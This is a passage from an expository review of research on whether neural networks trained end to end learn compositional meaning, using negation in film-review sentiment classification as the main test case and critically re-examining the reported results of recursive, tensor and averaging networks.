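# Do neural networks trained end to end learn to compose meaning? The evidence from negation and other compositional effects

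## Composition, negation and training end to end

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Linguists and philosophers use it to explain why a person who understands "the kitten sleeps" and knows the word "puppy" also understands "the puppy sleeps", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Neural networks now do most automatic language processing, and nobody programs them with rules for combining meanings. Their builders supply texts and the outputs they want, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) until its outputs roughly match. A network trained this way might learn a regular way of combining word meanings, or it might learn only which words tend to accompany which answers. The two can be hard to tell apart on ordinary text. Researchers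 have often used negation to test for the difference, at least since *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) reported a network that captured negation.

### A semantic rule for every syntactic rule

The informal principle leaves open what a meaning is and what counts as a way of combining. The logician Richard Montague gave it an exact form. Montague (1970), in *Universal grammar*, treated a language as an algebra, with a stock of basic expressions and a set of structural operations that build larger expressions out of smaller ones. Each structural operation F has a corresponding semantic operation G with the same number of inputs, and the function h that assigns meanings must satisfy

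h(F(a, b)) = G(h(a), h(b)).

Building a phrase and then taking its meaning must give the same result as taking the meanings of its parts and combining them. Suppose "walk" means the set of all walkers and "sing" the set of all singers. The grammatical rule that joins two verbs with "and" is then paired with a semantic rule that takes the overlap of two sets, so anyone who walks and sings also walks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives this example and the linguist Emmon Bach's name for the strategy of pairing rules this way, the "rule-to-rule hypothesis". A composition function, G, takes the representations of two or more parts and returns the representation of the whole.

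In "not very good", the grammar joins "very" to "good" with one operation and then adds "not" with another, so the meaning is G₂(not, G₁(very, good)). "Not" therefore acts on the meaning of "very good" as a whole. In the stricter, local version of the compositionality principle, G₂ has no access to the separate words inside that phrase.

Calculating a phrase's score from its words requires specific functions, and *Contextual Valence Shifters*, a 2006 chapter by Polanyi and Zaenen, defines some by hand. Words are scored for attitude from −3 to +3, with "clever" at +2. An intensifier adds or removes a point of strength, so "suspicious" is −2 and "deeply suspicious" is −3, while "efficient" is +2 and "rather efficient" is +1. "Not" flips the sign. If "good" is +2, then "very good" is +3 and "not very good" is −3.

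That scheme is perfectly compositional, but it wrongly ranks "not very good" as harsher than "not good", which scores −2. Most readers would take "not very good" as the milder of the two. The problem is the choice of G₂. A rule that moved the score four points towards the opposite pole, instead of flipping it, would give −2 for "not good" and −1 for "not very good", which is closer to how people talk. So the principle requires a composition function but doesn't specify which one, and a person or a training procedure still has to find it.

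The principle of compositionality alone constrains meanings even less than it seems to. A 1994 result by Zadrozny, covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), shows that any assignment of meanings can be made compositional by replacing the original meanings with suitably constructed new ones. An experiment on composition therefore has to fix the meanings beforehand, usually by choosing a narrow stand-in, such as how favourable a phrase in a film review is or whether one sentence follows from another.

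### Why negation is hard to fake

"Not" can attach to almost any phrase, so there are far too many negated phrases for a system to memorise. Its scope is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "the acting was not good but the script was brilliant", the scope ends before "but", and a system that applies "not" to the rest of the sentence will wrongly negate "brilliant". Polanyi and Zaenen acknowledged in a footnote that treating a whole clause as the scope was a simplification.

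The effect of "not" also depends on the word it negates. "Not good" is close to "bad", but "not terrible" is well short of "good". Flipping the sign of the score turns "terrible", at −3, into "not terrible" at +3, the same score as "very good".

A bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, cannot get negation right in general. In the simplest version, each word has a weight, and the sign of the sum determines whether the text is classified as positive or negative. The weight of "not" would have to be negative to make "good" positive and "not good" negative, but positive to make "bad" negative and "not bad" positive. A more elaborate model that still ignores order could handle all four phrases by treating certain pairs of words as special, but it would have to classify "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same way, since they contain the same words.

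Wiegand, Balahur, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *A Survey on the Role of Negation in Sentiment Analysis*, describe bag-of-words models as already fairly effective for sorting texts into positive and negative. Many sentences contain no negation, and in many that do, the other words are enough to identify the sentiment. A model can therefore score well overall without a composition function, which is why the most relevant experiments measure performance separately on sentences where counting words fails.

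### Rules written by hand

Counting positive and negative words fails often enough that researchers in the 2000s put real effort into rules. Polanyi and Zaenen quote a passage from *The Economist* that has six negative words and four positive ones, though its writer plainly favours deregulating the power industry. They proposed a list of "valence shifters", words that change the score of other words. The list includes "not" and "never", verbs such as "fail", and adverbs such as "barely".

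Moilanen and Pulman (2007), in *Sentiment composition*, went further and ran their rules on a parser's output, deriving the sentiment of each phrase from the sentiment of its parts. Their rules passed sentiment upward, reversed it or resolved conflicts. In "avoid trouble", "avoid" reverses the negative sentiment of "trouble", making the phrase positive. In "benefit fraud", the two words conflict, and the phrase takes the negative sentiment of "fraud". Both examples come from a later paper by Moilanen, Pulman and Zhang, *Packed Feelings and Ordered Sentiments*, whose dictionary had 57,103 entries classified by hand, including 1,700 reversers. The same paper describes explicit rules of this kind as very precise but likely to miss a good deal.

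Choi and Cardie (2008), in *Learning with Compositional Semantics as Structural Inference for Subsentential Sentiment Analysis*, measured how much composition helps in classifying short opinion expressions from news articles as positive or negative. A majority vote of positive and negative words was 86.5% accurate. Flipping the vote whenever the expression contained "not" or a similar function word lowered accuracy to 82.0%. This rule fails on sentences like "They could not eliminate my doubt", where "eliminate" is also a negator and cancels out "not", so flipping once gives the wrong answer. Counting such verbs and nouns as negators raised accuracy to 87.7%, and rules that applied each negator to its own argument, instead of to the whole expression, raised it to 89.7%. A classifier that learned from labelled examples without compositional rules reached 89.1%, and a combination of learning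 and rules reached 90.7%.

The gaps among the top results are small, and annotators had already marked where each expression began and ended, which removed part of the difficulty. The drop to 82.0% is more instructive because it shows that handling negation only partially can do more harm than not handling it at all.

### Learning everything from examples

In the rule systems, and in most learning systems of the time, people decided what information the machine would use. Semantic role labelling, for example, is the task of working out who did what to whom. A typical system first produced a parse tree, which groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. From the tree it computed features that researchers had designed, such as the path from a word to the verb or whether the sentence was active or passive. A learning algorithm then took these features as its input. End-to-end training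 instead fits all of a network's weights to examples of inputs and outputs, with no hand-crafted features or rules in between.

Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, made the case for doing this with language. Their network starts from a table that gives each of 100,000 words a vector, here a list of 50 numbers. (The general term for a vector that stands for a word, sentence or image inside a network is an embedding.) At the start the numbers are random. Further layers combine the vectors of neighbouring words and end in a score for each possible label, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. Training then repeats one small step. It picks an example x with the correct label y and changes all the weights θ, the word vectors included, in the direction that makes the correct label more probable:

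θ ← θ + λ · ∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ

The learning rate λ sets the size of the step. The derivative measures how much each weight contributed to the result, and backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the output through the layers. Most authors describe updating the weights this way as moving downhill on the error, hence the name "gradient descent".

Trained on labelled data alone, the network did not beat the engineered systems, and its word vectors were poor. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "persuade" and "blackstock", because most words appear too rarely in the labelled text for the network to learn good vectors for them. So Collobert and colleagues first trained it on about 852 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reuters. They trained it to score a real stretch of eleven words higher than a copy with the middle word replaced. After this, the nearest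 neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium, Germany and other European countries, and scores rose on all four of their tasks.

| Task | Engineered system | Network, labelled data only | Network, word vectors from unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (accuracy, %) | 97.24 | 96.37 | 97.20 |
| Grouping words into phrases (F1) | 94.29 | 90.33 | 93.63 |
| Names of people, places etc. (F1) | 89.31 | 81.47 | 88.67 |
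| Semantic roles (F1) | 77.92 | 70.99 | 74.15 |

F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it found. The network nearly caught up on three tasks but stayed almost four points behind on semantic roles, where sentence structure matters most and the rival system had several parse trees to work from. None of the four tasks tests composition directly, but the pattern suggests that the network learned about individual words from raw text more easily than it learned how they fit together.

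Word vectors of this kind are also awkward for studying negation, because they reflect the contexts in which a word appears. Opposites appear in much the same contexts, so they often end up with similar vectors, as Socher and colleagues point out. In Collobert and colleagues' table, the ten nearest neighbours of "Jesus" include both "God" and "Satan". A network that has to tell "good" from "bad" needs further training on a task where the difference matters.

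Later experiments mostly use other designs, which in their standard forms receive no parse tree. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time, using the same function after each word to update a vector that summarizes the text so far. Information about a "not" must stay in that vector until the relevant words arrive. A transformer, the design behind most current language systems, processes all the positions in a text together. Its attention heads move information between positions, so "not" can affect "good" directly even when other words separate them, and many layers repeat the process. A pretrained language model is a network, now usually a transformer, that has first been trained to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous quantity of text. Developers then train it further on a particular task or give it instructions in ordinary language.

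### Representing, finding and extending a composition function

"Does the network learn to compose?" runs together at least three questions, and the evidence answers them differently.

One question is whether a network can represent a suitable composition function, meaning that some setting of its weights would compute it. The weighted bag of words cannot, as the arithmetic above shows. A network that can multiply one input by another can represent a simple flip, since "not" can multiply the sentiment of its phrase by −1.

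Training may not find that setting. Socher and colleagues tried making their composition function more powerful by adding a second layer, and found the result hard to optimise. Another obstacle is that gradient descent adjusts the weights only to lower the error on the training examples. If nine in ten training sentences with "not" are negative, treating "not" as a mildly unpleasant word already gets most of them right, and little error is left to push the weights towards anything better. Such a shortcut relies on a surface cue, which gives the right answer on common examples but the wrong one when the cue doesn't match the meaning.

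The remaining question is whether what the network has learned holds outside its training data. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of parts that appeared in training. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) distinguishes lexical generalisation, where a known word appears in a new position, from structural generalisation, where a known phrase structure does. If "hedgehog" appeared in training only as the subject of a sentence, interpreting "The baby liked the hedgehog" is a lexical test. If phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects, interpreting a sentence with one as its subject is a structural test.

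Correct answers on familiar phrases are weak evidence that a network composes meaning. It may have memorised "not very good" whole, as a person may have memorised "better late than never", even though a linguist could analyse that phrase into parts. Examining the network's internal representations helps only to a limited extent because, as Moisio and colleagues note from earlier work, a network can contain compositional representations and still fail to behave compositionally. If a small transformer fails on a new structure, its architecture may be unsuitable, or it may have seen too few kinds of phrase in training. Moisio and colleagues think it premature to blame the architecture.

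## The 2013 recursive network said to capture negation

Before 2013, sentiment datasets usually gave one label to a whole sentence or document. If "not a bad journey at all" is labeled only as positive, a network has to infer that "bad" and "a bad journey" are negative and that "not" makes the whole phrase positive. Socher and colleagues thought this was too little information to learn composition from, so they set out to label every phrase within each sentence as well.

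The 2011 network in *Semi-Supervised Recursive Autoencoders for Predicting Sentiment Distributions* (Socher, Pennington and colleagues) illustrates the problem. It was trained with sentiment labels for whole sentences only. The network joins the two neighbouring words that it can best reconstruct from a single combined vector, treats the result as a new word, and repeats until one vector is left. It had no sentiment dictionary, parser or negation rules, yet it sorted film-review sentences into positive and negative with 77.7% accuracy, slightly ahead of the best system with hand-designed features (77.3%).

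In *Cutting Recursive Autoencoder Trees*, Scheible and Schütze (2013) then checked whether the network's predicted sentiment reversed at the point where "not", "no" or "never" joined its neighbour. It did so about 31% of the time. Not every negator should reverse sentiment, so they also had two people judge ten of the trees, and the judges accepted only three. The network tended to join frequent words first, so "not" combined with "a" before reaching "bad". Accuracy was 76.8% with the full trees and 77.3% with only the trained word vectors and no trees, so the network's score evidently didn't depend on its composition function.

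### A label on every phrase

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank starts from 10,662 excerpts of reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. The Stanford Parser, a separate program, split them into 11,855 sentences and produced a parse tree for each, dividing every phrase longer than one word into two parts. The trees contain 215,154 different phrases, from single words to complete sentences. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, three workers to a phrase. They saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of a sentence wouldn't influence their ratings. Most workers used only a few positions, and the researchers reduced the ratings to five classes, from very negative to very positive.

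The ratings record how positive or negative a phrase seems to a reader, which can differ from the critic's verdict on the film. In the *Supplementary Material*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "empty and unsatisfying". Rotten Tomatoes counted the review as favourable because it awarded three stars out of five. The reader's impression is better for studying composition because it depends on the words in the phrase rather than the star rating. But it still captures little of a phrase's meaning. For example, "the newspaper" and "investigate" are both rated neutral.

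### Three composition functions

Socher and colleagues compared three networks on this data, all of which work upwards through the parse tree. For "not very good", they compute a vector for "very good" from the vectors of its two words, then a vector for the whole phrase from "not" and "very good". At every node, a small classifier converts the vector into probabilities for the five classes. Training lowers the combined error across all nodes by adjusting both the word vectors and the composition function.

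This design makes the networks compositional in the strict, local sense, whatever their weights are. The experiment can therefore show whether training found a composition function that matches how people read, but not that training made the networks compositional.

The plain recursive network has the simplest function. Write b and c for the vectors of the left and right parts, each a list of d numbers, and [b; c] for the list of 2d numbers that results from putting one after the other. The vector of the phrase is then

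p = f(W[b; c]).

W is a table of weights with d rows and 2d columns, so each number in p starts as a weighted sum of the numbers in b and c. The function f, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), then maps each sum to a number between −1 and 1. The network uses the same W at every node of every tree.

Socher, Huval and colleagues (2012), in *Semantic Compositionality through Recursive Matrix-Vector Spaces*, doubted that one fixed W could handle every word that modifies another. Their matrix-vector network gives each word a vector for its own meaning and a matrix for what it does to its neighbour. If B and C are the matrices of the two parts,

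p = f(W[Cb; Bc]).

Each part's matrix multiplies the other part's vector before W combines the two results. "Extremely" can have a vector close to zero and a matrix that magnifies its neighbour's vector, and "not" can have a matrix that flips its neighbour's vector. A second formula combines B and C into a matrix for the phrase, so the phrase can modify its neighbours too.

In one of the 2012 tests, the networks predicted how the star ratings of film reviews would be distributed when a review contained a given pair of words, such as "fairly sad". They were trained on 4,211 pairs and tested on 1,804 new ones. The average error, measured as the divergence between the predicted and actual distributions, was 0.091 for the matrix-vector network and 0.093 for the plain one. This tiny difference came mostly from the few test pairs that contained "not". For "not annoying", the plain network predicted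 ratings much like those for "unbelievably annoying", while the matrix-vector network predicted slightly positive ones. On this evidence, Socher and colleagues called the matrix-vector network "the only model that is able to properly negate sentiment". The same network also learned "and" and "not" as exact logical operations from six small examples, with true coded as 1 and false as 0. They described this ability as necessary but not sufficient for handling real text.

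A matrix for every word is expensive. With vectors of 30 numbers, each word in the vocabulary needs another 900. The recursive neural tensor network, introduced in 2013, drops the word matrices and uses one more powerful function everywhere:

p = f([b; c]ᵀ V [b; c] + W[b; c]).

The second term is the plain network's. In the first term, V is a tensor, here a stack of d square tables with 2d rows and 2d columns each. Call the combined list x = [b; c]. Table number i multiplies every number in x by every number in x, weights each product and adds up the results:

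hᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ xⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ xₖ.

This gives one number per table, d in all. The network adds them to W[b; c] and squashes the total. Some of the products multiply a number from b by one from c, which lets one part of the phrase change the effect of the other. If every entry of V is zero, this reduces to the plain network.

When each vector has 30 numbers, W has 1,800 weights and V has 108,000. Socher and colleagues argued that size alone didn't explain the tensor network's better results, because every model did best with vectors of 25 to 35 numbers and did worse with larger ones. The matrix-vector network also had far more weights than either of the others.

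### What multiplying does for "not"

A small example shows why the products matter. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, the first for sentiment and the second for whether the word is a negator. "Good" is (0.6, 0), "terrible" is (−0.8, 0) and "not" is (0, 1). Next to a neutral word, "good" gives the phrase a sentiment number of tanh(0.6) = 0.54, and "terrible" gives it tanh(−0.8) = −0.66.

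A network that only adds might learn to subtract 0.8 when the left-hand word is a negator:

- "not good": tanh(0.6 − 0.8) = −0.20
- "not terrible": tanh(−0.8 − 0.8) = −0.92

"Not good" comes out right, but "not terrible" is now worse than "terrible". Changing the weight doesn't help, because it moves both phrases in the same direction, as in the weighted bag of words, and tanh preserves the order of its inputs.

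Now subtract only 0.3 for the negator, and add a term that multiplies the negator number by the sentiment number, with a weight of −1.5:

- "not good": tanh(0.6 − 0.3 − 1.5 × 1 × 0.6) = tanh(−0.6) = −0.54
- "not terrible": tanh(−0.8 − 0.3 − 1.5 × 1 × (−0.8)) = tanh(0.1) = 0.10

The product takes its sign from the word that "not" modifies, so it lowers "good" and raises "terrible". The small subtraction keeps "not terrible" close to neutral, where most readers would put it.

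The plain network can also negate. İrsoy and Cardie (2014), in *Modeling Compositionality with Multiplicative Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that additive networks with a squashing function can in theory model arbitrary functions, though they may need a great many units. Two units are enough for a simple flip of sentiment. Let one number in the phrase vector be tanh(c₁ − 5b₂) and another be tanh(−c₁ − 5 + 5b₂), where c₁ is the right-hand word's sentiment and b₂ is 1 for a negator and 0 otherwise. Without "not", the second number is near −1 and the first rises with the sentiment. With "not", the first is near −1 and the second falls as the sentiment rises. Any later step that adds the two numbers gets the flip. Training has to happen upon this arrangement, though, whereas the tensor network needs only one weight of the right sign.

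On clean data, training can apparently find an adequate way to compose meaning without products. Bowman (2013), in *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, used almost the same tensor function on 12,000 pairs of artificial sentences with their parse trees supplied. The network had to recognise, for example, that "all puppy bark" is equivalent to "no puppy (not bark)". It learned familiar patterns of inference perfectly and generalised to many new ones, with a few failures. Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, tested the plain network as well as the tensor version, and both generalised well in three experiments on artificial logic. The choice of function made more difference on film reviews, which are messier.

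### Scores on film reviews

The tensor network scored highest on every overall measure. The first three rows of the table show standard classifiers that use counts of words or neighbouring word pairs. The figures are percentages correct.

| Model | Five classes, all phrases | Five classes, whole sentences | Positive or negative, whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, single words | 67.2 | 41.0 | 81.8 |
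| Support vector machine, single words | 64.3 | 40.7 | 79.4 |
| Naive Bayes, word pairs | 71.0 | 41.9 | 83.1 |
| Average of word vectors | 73.3 | 32.7 | 80.1 |
| Plain recursive network | 79.0 | 43.2 | 82.4 |
| Matrix-vector network | 78.7 | 44.4 | 82.9 |
| Tensor network | 80.7 | 45.7 | 85.4 |

The 80.7% accuracy covers phrases of every length, and most of the short ones are neutral, which makes them easier to classify. On whole sentences, accuracy on the same five-way task drops to 45.7%. The 85.4% accuracy excludes neutral sentences, which make up about a fifth of the data.

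Socher and colleagues presented 85.4% as an advance from 80%, but the earlier systems had trained without the new phrase labels. With those labels, simply counting word pairs reached 83.1%, ahead of both the plain and the matrix-vector networks. Word pairs include "not good", so this baseline can pick up the commonest negations without composing anything. The tensor network's lead over it was 2.3 points, or about 42 of the 1,821 test sentences. (A later model, the deep averaging network, put the value of word order on this task in further doubt.)

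In the supplement, Socher and colleagues also report results for networks trained on sentence labels alone. The plain network scored 78.2%, the matrix-vector network 80.0% and the tensor network 79.8%. Adding phrase labels raised the tensor network's score by 5.6 points and the matrix-vector network's by 2.9. So the tensor network showed no advantage over the matrix-vector network until it also had people's sentiment labels for the intermediate phrases. Socher and colleagues suggest this is because sentence labels give a network no explicit information about how the parts interact.

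A Stanford news story about the system used two sentences by Christopher Manning, one of its developers, to show what word counting misses. "Unlike the surreal Leon, this movie is weird but likeable" is favourable. Moving "but likeable" to just after "surreal" makes it unfavourable without changing any of the words. The tensor network got both right. Manning wrote the pair for this purpose in about five minutes. He said in the same story that computers were still a long way from understanding language as people do.

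A systematic test of "but" went less well. Socher and colleagues used the 131 test sentences of the form "X but Y" in which X and Y differ in sentiment. An answer counted as correct only if the network correctly classified X, Y and the larger phrase containing "but" and Y. The tensor network scored 41%, the matrix-vector network 37%, the plain network 36% and a word-pair model 27%. The tensor network therefore got about 54 sentences right, about seven more than the plain network. An early abstract, still on Stanford's *Deeply Moving* project page, describes the tensor network as the only model to capture both "but" and negation accurately. The published abstract sensibly limits the claim to negation. Other researchers later tried building a rule for "but" into training.

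### The negation test

To test negation, Socher and colleagues negated some positive and some negative sentences. The network was counted as correct on a negated positive sentence if its prediction changed from positive to negative. For a negated negative sentence, the prediction only had to become more positive than it was for the original, since "not terrible" needn't mean good.

| Model | Negated positive sentences | Negated negative sentences |
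|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, word pairs | 19.0% | 27.3% |
| Plain recursive network | 33.3% | 45.5% |
| Matrix-vector network | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| Tensor network | 71.4% | 81.8% |

These percentages rest on very few sentences. There were 21 positive ones, so the tensor network got 15 right, the matrix-vector network 11, the plain network seven and the word-pair classifier four. The supplement says there were also 21 negative sentences, but either that number or the percentages must be wrong. Getting 17 of 21 right would be 81.0% and 18 would be 85.7%, so the reported 81.8% is impossible. All four percentages for the negative set would fit 11 sentences (with three, five, six and nine correct) or 22.

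The tensor network's score of 15 out of 21 gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 86% for its true success rate. Its lead of four sentences over the matrix-vector network could easily be luck. Even in the most favourable case, where it got every sentence right that the matrix-vector network did, plus four more, two equally good networks would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. Its lead of eight sentences over the plain network is less likely to be luck.

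The sentences also came from the development set, which the researchers had used to choose settings such as the vector size. The researchers edited the sentences to make them easy to negate, and some of the edits went beyond negation. The opposite of "I just loved every minute of this film" was "I didn't like a single minute of this film", which also replaces "loved" with "like". Other pairs replace "pretty amazing" with "failed" and "most compelling" with "least compelling". A network can get pairs like these right by knowing which words are negative, such as "failed". Most of the published examples do insert an ordinary "not", "doesn't" or "neither", so the test measures both composition and vocabulary.

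The lenient criterion on negative sentences is also a problem because it counted any increase in positive output, however small. A network whose output moved up or down at random would be correct half the time, and the plain and matrix-vector networks both scored close to that. The size of the change is better evidence. Negating a negative sentence raised the tensor network's positive output by 0.35 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average changes for the other three models were within 0.01 of zero. Negating a positive sentence lowered the positive output of all four models, the tensor network's by the most (0.57). The other three models thus behaved much as if "not" were an unpleasant word, which would lower the positive output for a positive sentence but barely change it for a negative one, where it is already low.

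That contrast is the strongest support for the published claim that the tensor network is "the only model" to capture negation and its scope "accurately". But "only" refers to a comparison of four models, which didn't include any system with hand-written negation rules, such as Moilanen and Pulman's, although those had existed for six years. The same claim had been made for the matrix-vector network in 2012, and it didn't hold up on a slightly harder test. "Accurately" is generous for a network that missed six of 21 straightforward reversals. The data do support the claim that, of these four models, only the tensor network had learned that "not" pushes positive and negative phrases in opposite directions.

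### The structure came from outside

The claim also covers the scope of negation, but the parser determined that scope, so the network never had to find it. Before the tensor network processed "It's definitely not dull", the parse tree had already fixed which phrase "not" would combine with. In terms of Montague's equation, h(F(a, b)) = G(h(a), h(b)), the parser supplied the structural operations F, the Mechanical Turk workers supplied the sentiment part of h for every phrase in the training trees, and the network had to learn G. Montague allowed a different G for each grammatical rule, but the tensor network used the same G for all of them.

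The network was trained end to end only in a loose sense, because it depended on another program's analysis of the grammar and on several hundred thousand human judgments. Richard Socher told Stanford's news service that a main aim was to "get away from human experts having to create algorithms with so many rules". The team achieved this for the composition function. Nobody told the network what "not" does, whereas earlier rule systems had needed people to classify thousands of words by hand.

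İrsoy and Cardie's experiment gives some idea of what the trees contributed. They used the same kind of multiplication in a recurrent network, which needs no parser. It classified 43.5% of whole sentences correctly on the five-way task, compared with 45.7% for the tensor network. The loss of 2.2 points is modest, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether the extra errors fell on negated sentences. An additive recurrent network reached 43.1%, but it used 315 numbers in its running summary of the text, while the multiplicative one used 20. This fits İrsoy and Cardie's point that additive networks need more units.

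### How real negators behave

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) published a larger study of negation on the same treebank, *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*. They collected 2,261 cases in which "not", "no", "never" or a combination such as "didn't" joins directly to a phrase. They used 1,845 for fitting and 416 for testing, and measured how well various rules predict the human rating of the negated phrase. Ratings run from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), and the error is the average distance between the predicted and human ratings.

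| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.280 |
| Reverse the sentiment of the phrase | 0.148 |
| Shift it by a fixed amount towards the other pole | 0.145 |
| Shift it by an amount that depends on the negator and on whether the phrase is positive | 0.139 |
| The same, but recall the rating of any negated phrase seen in training | 0.122 |
| Tensor network | 0.110 |
| Tensor network that also receives the human rating of the phrase before negation | 0.106 |

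Reversing and shifting, the two rules that hand-built systems relied on, do about equally badly. Adding "not" to phrases with the same rating can leave them with very different ratings. The effect also depends on the negator. "Is never" changed ratings by 0.26 on average, significantly more than "do not", and four of the five most common negators changed positive and negative phrases by different amounts. Some words that linguists usually class as weakeners, including "barely" and "unlikely", had effects as large as those of certain negators. A hand-written rule that accounted for these differences would need many exceptions.

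The tensor network had learned a better function than any of these rules, even though the rules started from the human rating of the phrase being negated and the network had to compute everything from the words. It also beat the method that recalls whole phrases, so it hadn't simply memorized that "not very good" is mildly negative. The 416 test cases provide much firmer evidence than the original 21 sentences. The result favours a learned composition function over a simple fixed one. But Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the tensor network with the plain or matrix-vector networks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from multiplying.

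The network's errors also grew steadily with the depth of the phrase in the parse tree. Giving the network the human rating of the phrase being negated made no difference up to a depth of four, but it helped with deeper phrases. This suggests that some of the error in deeper phrases came from scoring the long phrase wrongly before applying "not".

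## Two re-tests on film reviews: ignoring word order, and adding a rule for "but"

Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, built a deep averaging network, which ignores word order. It classified 86.3% of whole test sentences correctly, compared with 85.4% for the tensor network on the same sentences two years earlier. It needs no parser, and training it on sentence labels takes under five minutes on one laptop core.

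### What an average can represent

The network looks up a vector for each word, averages the vectors and passes the average through a few layers. For a sentence of n words with vectors v₁ to vₙ,

z₀ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

z₁ = f(W₁z₀ + b₁)

z₂ = f(W₂z₁ + b₂)

and so on. Each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Iyyer and colleagues used three layers of 300 numbers on the film reviews, with a classifier on top.

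Without the layers, this would be much like the weighted bag of words, in which "not" pushes every sentence in the same direction. The layers let the effect of one word depend on which other words are present. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, s for sentiment and n for negation, with "good" at (1, 0), "bad" at (−1, 0) and "not" at (0, 1). Let the first layer compute t = s + 3n from the average, and let the output be

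max(0, t) − 3 · max(0, t − 1) − 0.5.

| Phrase | Average (s, n) | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.5 |
| good | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| not bad | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| not good | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | −1.5 |

All four signs are correct, so some setting of the weights handles "not bad". But like any model that ignores word order, the network can't distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", because their averages are identical and no later layer can separate them. It can detect that a sentence contains "not" and "bad", but not whether "not" applies to "bad".

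Sentence length is also a problem. In a sentence of twenty words, "not" supplies a twentieth of the average, and the layers have to magnify that small difference enough to change the answer. They can do this to some extent. Iyyer and colleagues took the sentence "the film's performances were awesome" and replaced the last word in turn with "cool", "okay", "underwhelming" and "the worst". All four replacements moved the plain average by about the same small amount. With each added layer, the negative versions moved further from the original than the mild ones did.

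### Where the 86.3% comes from

The averaging network beat the tensor network by 0.9 points, or about 16 test sentences. Unlike the tensor network, the averaging network started with word vectors called GloVe, which another program had already learned from a huge collection of web pages.

| Model | Five classes, whole sentences (%) | Positive or negative, whole sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average without layers, GloVe vectors | 43.6 | 83.6 |
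| Averaging network, random vectors at the start | 45.4 | 83.2 |
| Averaging network, GloVe vectors | 47.7 | 86.3 |
| Averaging network, GloVe vectors, sentence labels only | 46.9 | 85.7 |
| Tensor network | 45.7 | 85.4 |
| Deep recursive network, GloVe vectors | 49.8 | 86.6 |

When its word vectors started out random, the averaging network scored 83.2%, below the tensor network. So the result shows that on this benchmark, knowing more about individual words helps at least as much as a more powerful composition function, not that averaging is a better way to combine words. Opposites tend to have similar vectors, but a classifier can still separate them. Iyyer and colleagues trained a simple one on the GloVe vectors of 3,000 positive and negative words, and it sorted 1,000 new words with over 95% accuracy.

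The averaging network also lost only 0.6 points when it was trained without labels for phrases, while the tensor network lost 5.6. Those labels were meant to teach composition, and the averaging network doesn't compose phrases.

### Sentences with both "not" and "but"

Iyyer and colleagues looked for sentences in which word order ought to matter. They collected 92 from the treebank, 48 positive and 44 negative, each containing "but" and a "not" or "n't". They compared their network with a deep recursive network by İrsoy and Cardie, which stacks several recursive layers over a parse tree.

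On the five-class scale, the averaging network got 53.3% of these sentences right and the recursive network 51.1%, a difference of two sentences. Both did better here than on the whole test set, which is odd for a set chosen to be hard. Both networks did well on sentences with "not" that were negative, but badly on those that were positive. The averaging network got 31 of the 44 negative sentences right and 18 of the 48 positive ones (37.5%), while the recursive network got 27 of the negative sentences and 20 of the positive ones (41.7%).

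It is not entirely clear how strongly the networks leaned towards "negative". In their talk slides, Iyyer and colleagues put the share of negative predictions at around 70% for both networks. In the published paper, they give 60.9% for the averaging network and 55.4% for the recursive one, and call this an overwhelming tendency. Since 48% of the sentences were negative, the averaging network labelled 12 too many as negative and the recursive one seven too many. The low accuracy on positive sentences also looks worse than it is, because calling a positive sentence "very positive" counts as wrong on a five-class scale.

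The four short sentences that Iyyer and colleagues made up are more informative. Both networks classified "this movie was good", "this movie was bad" and "this movie was not good" correctly. Both misclassified "the movie was not bad" as negative, although the recursive network rated it as less negative than the averaging network. The averaging network predicted negative sentiment even when its input was only "not" or "n't", because it had learned the shortcut of treating negators as unpleasant words.

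Both networks failed on "not bad" because training didn't find the right weights, not because they couldn't represent the phrase's meaning. The table of four phrases gives weights with which an averaging network gets it right, and the recursive network had a parse tree that joined "not" to "bad" before anything else. Iyyer and colleagues thought that better composition functions and more labelled negation would both be necessary.

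None of this was visible in the benchmark scores. A network with no information about which word "not" applies to scored 86.3%, and one with that information in its parse tree scored 86.6%.

### Whether parse trees help at all

The averaging network differs from the tensor network in several ways, so comparing them can't show whether the parse tree itself was useful. In *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?*, Li, Luong and colleagues (2015) kept the networks as similar as they could and changed the order in which the words combine. Their main comparison used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design with gates that control how much of the running summary to keep at each step. One version worked up a parse tree. Another read the sentence word by word in both directions. A third split the sentence at its punctuation marks, read each piece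 separately and then combined the pieces.

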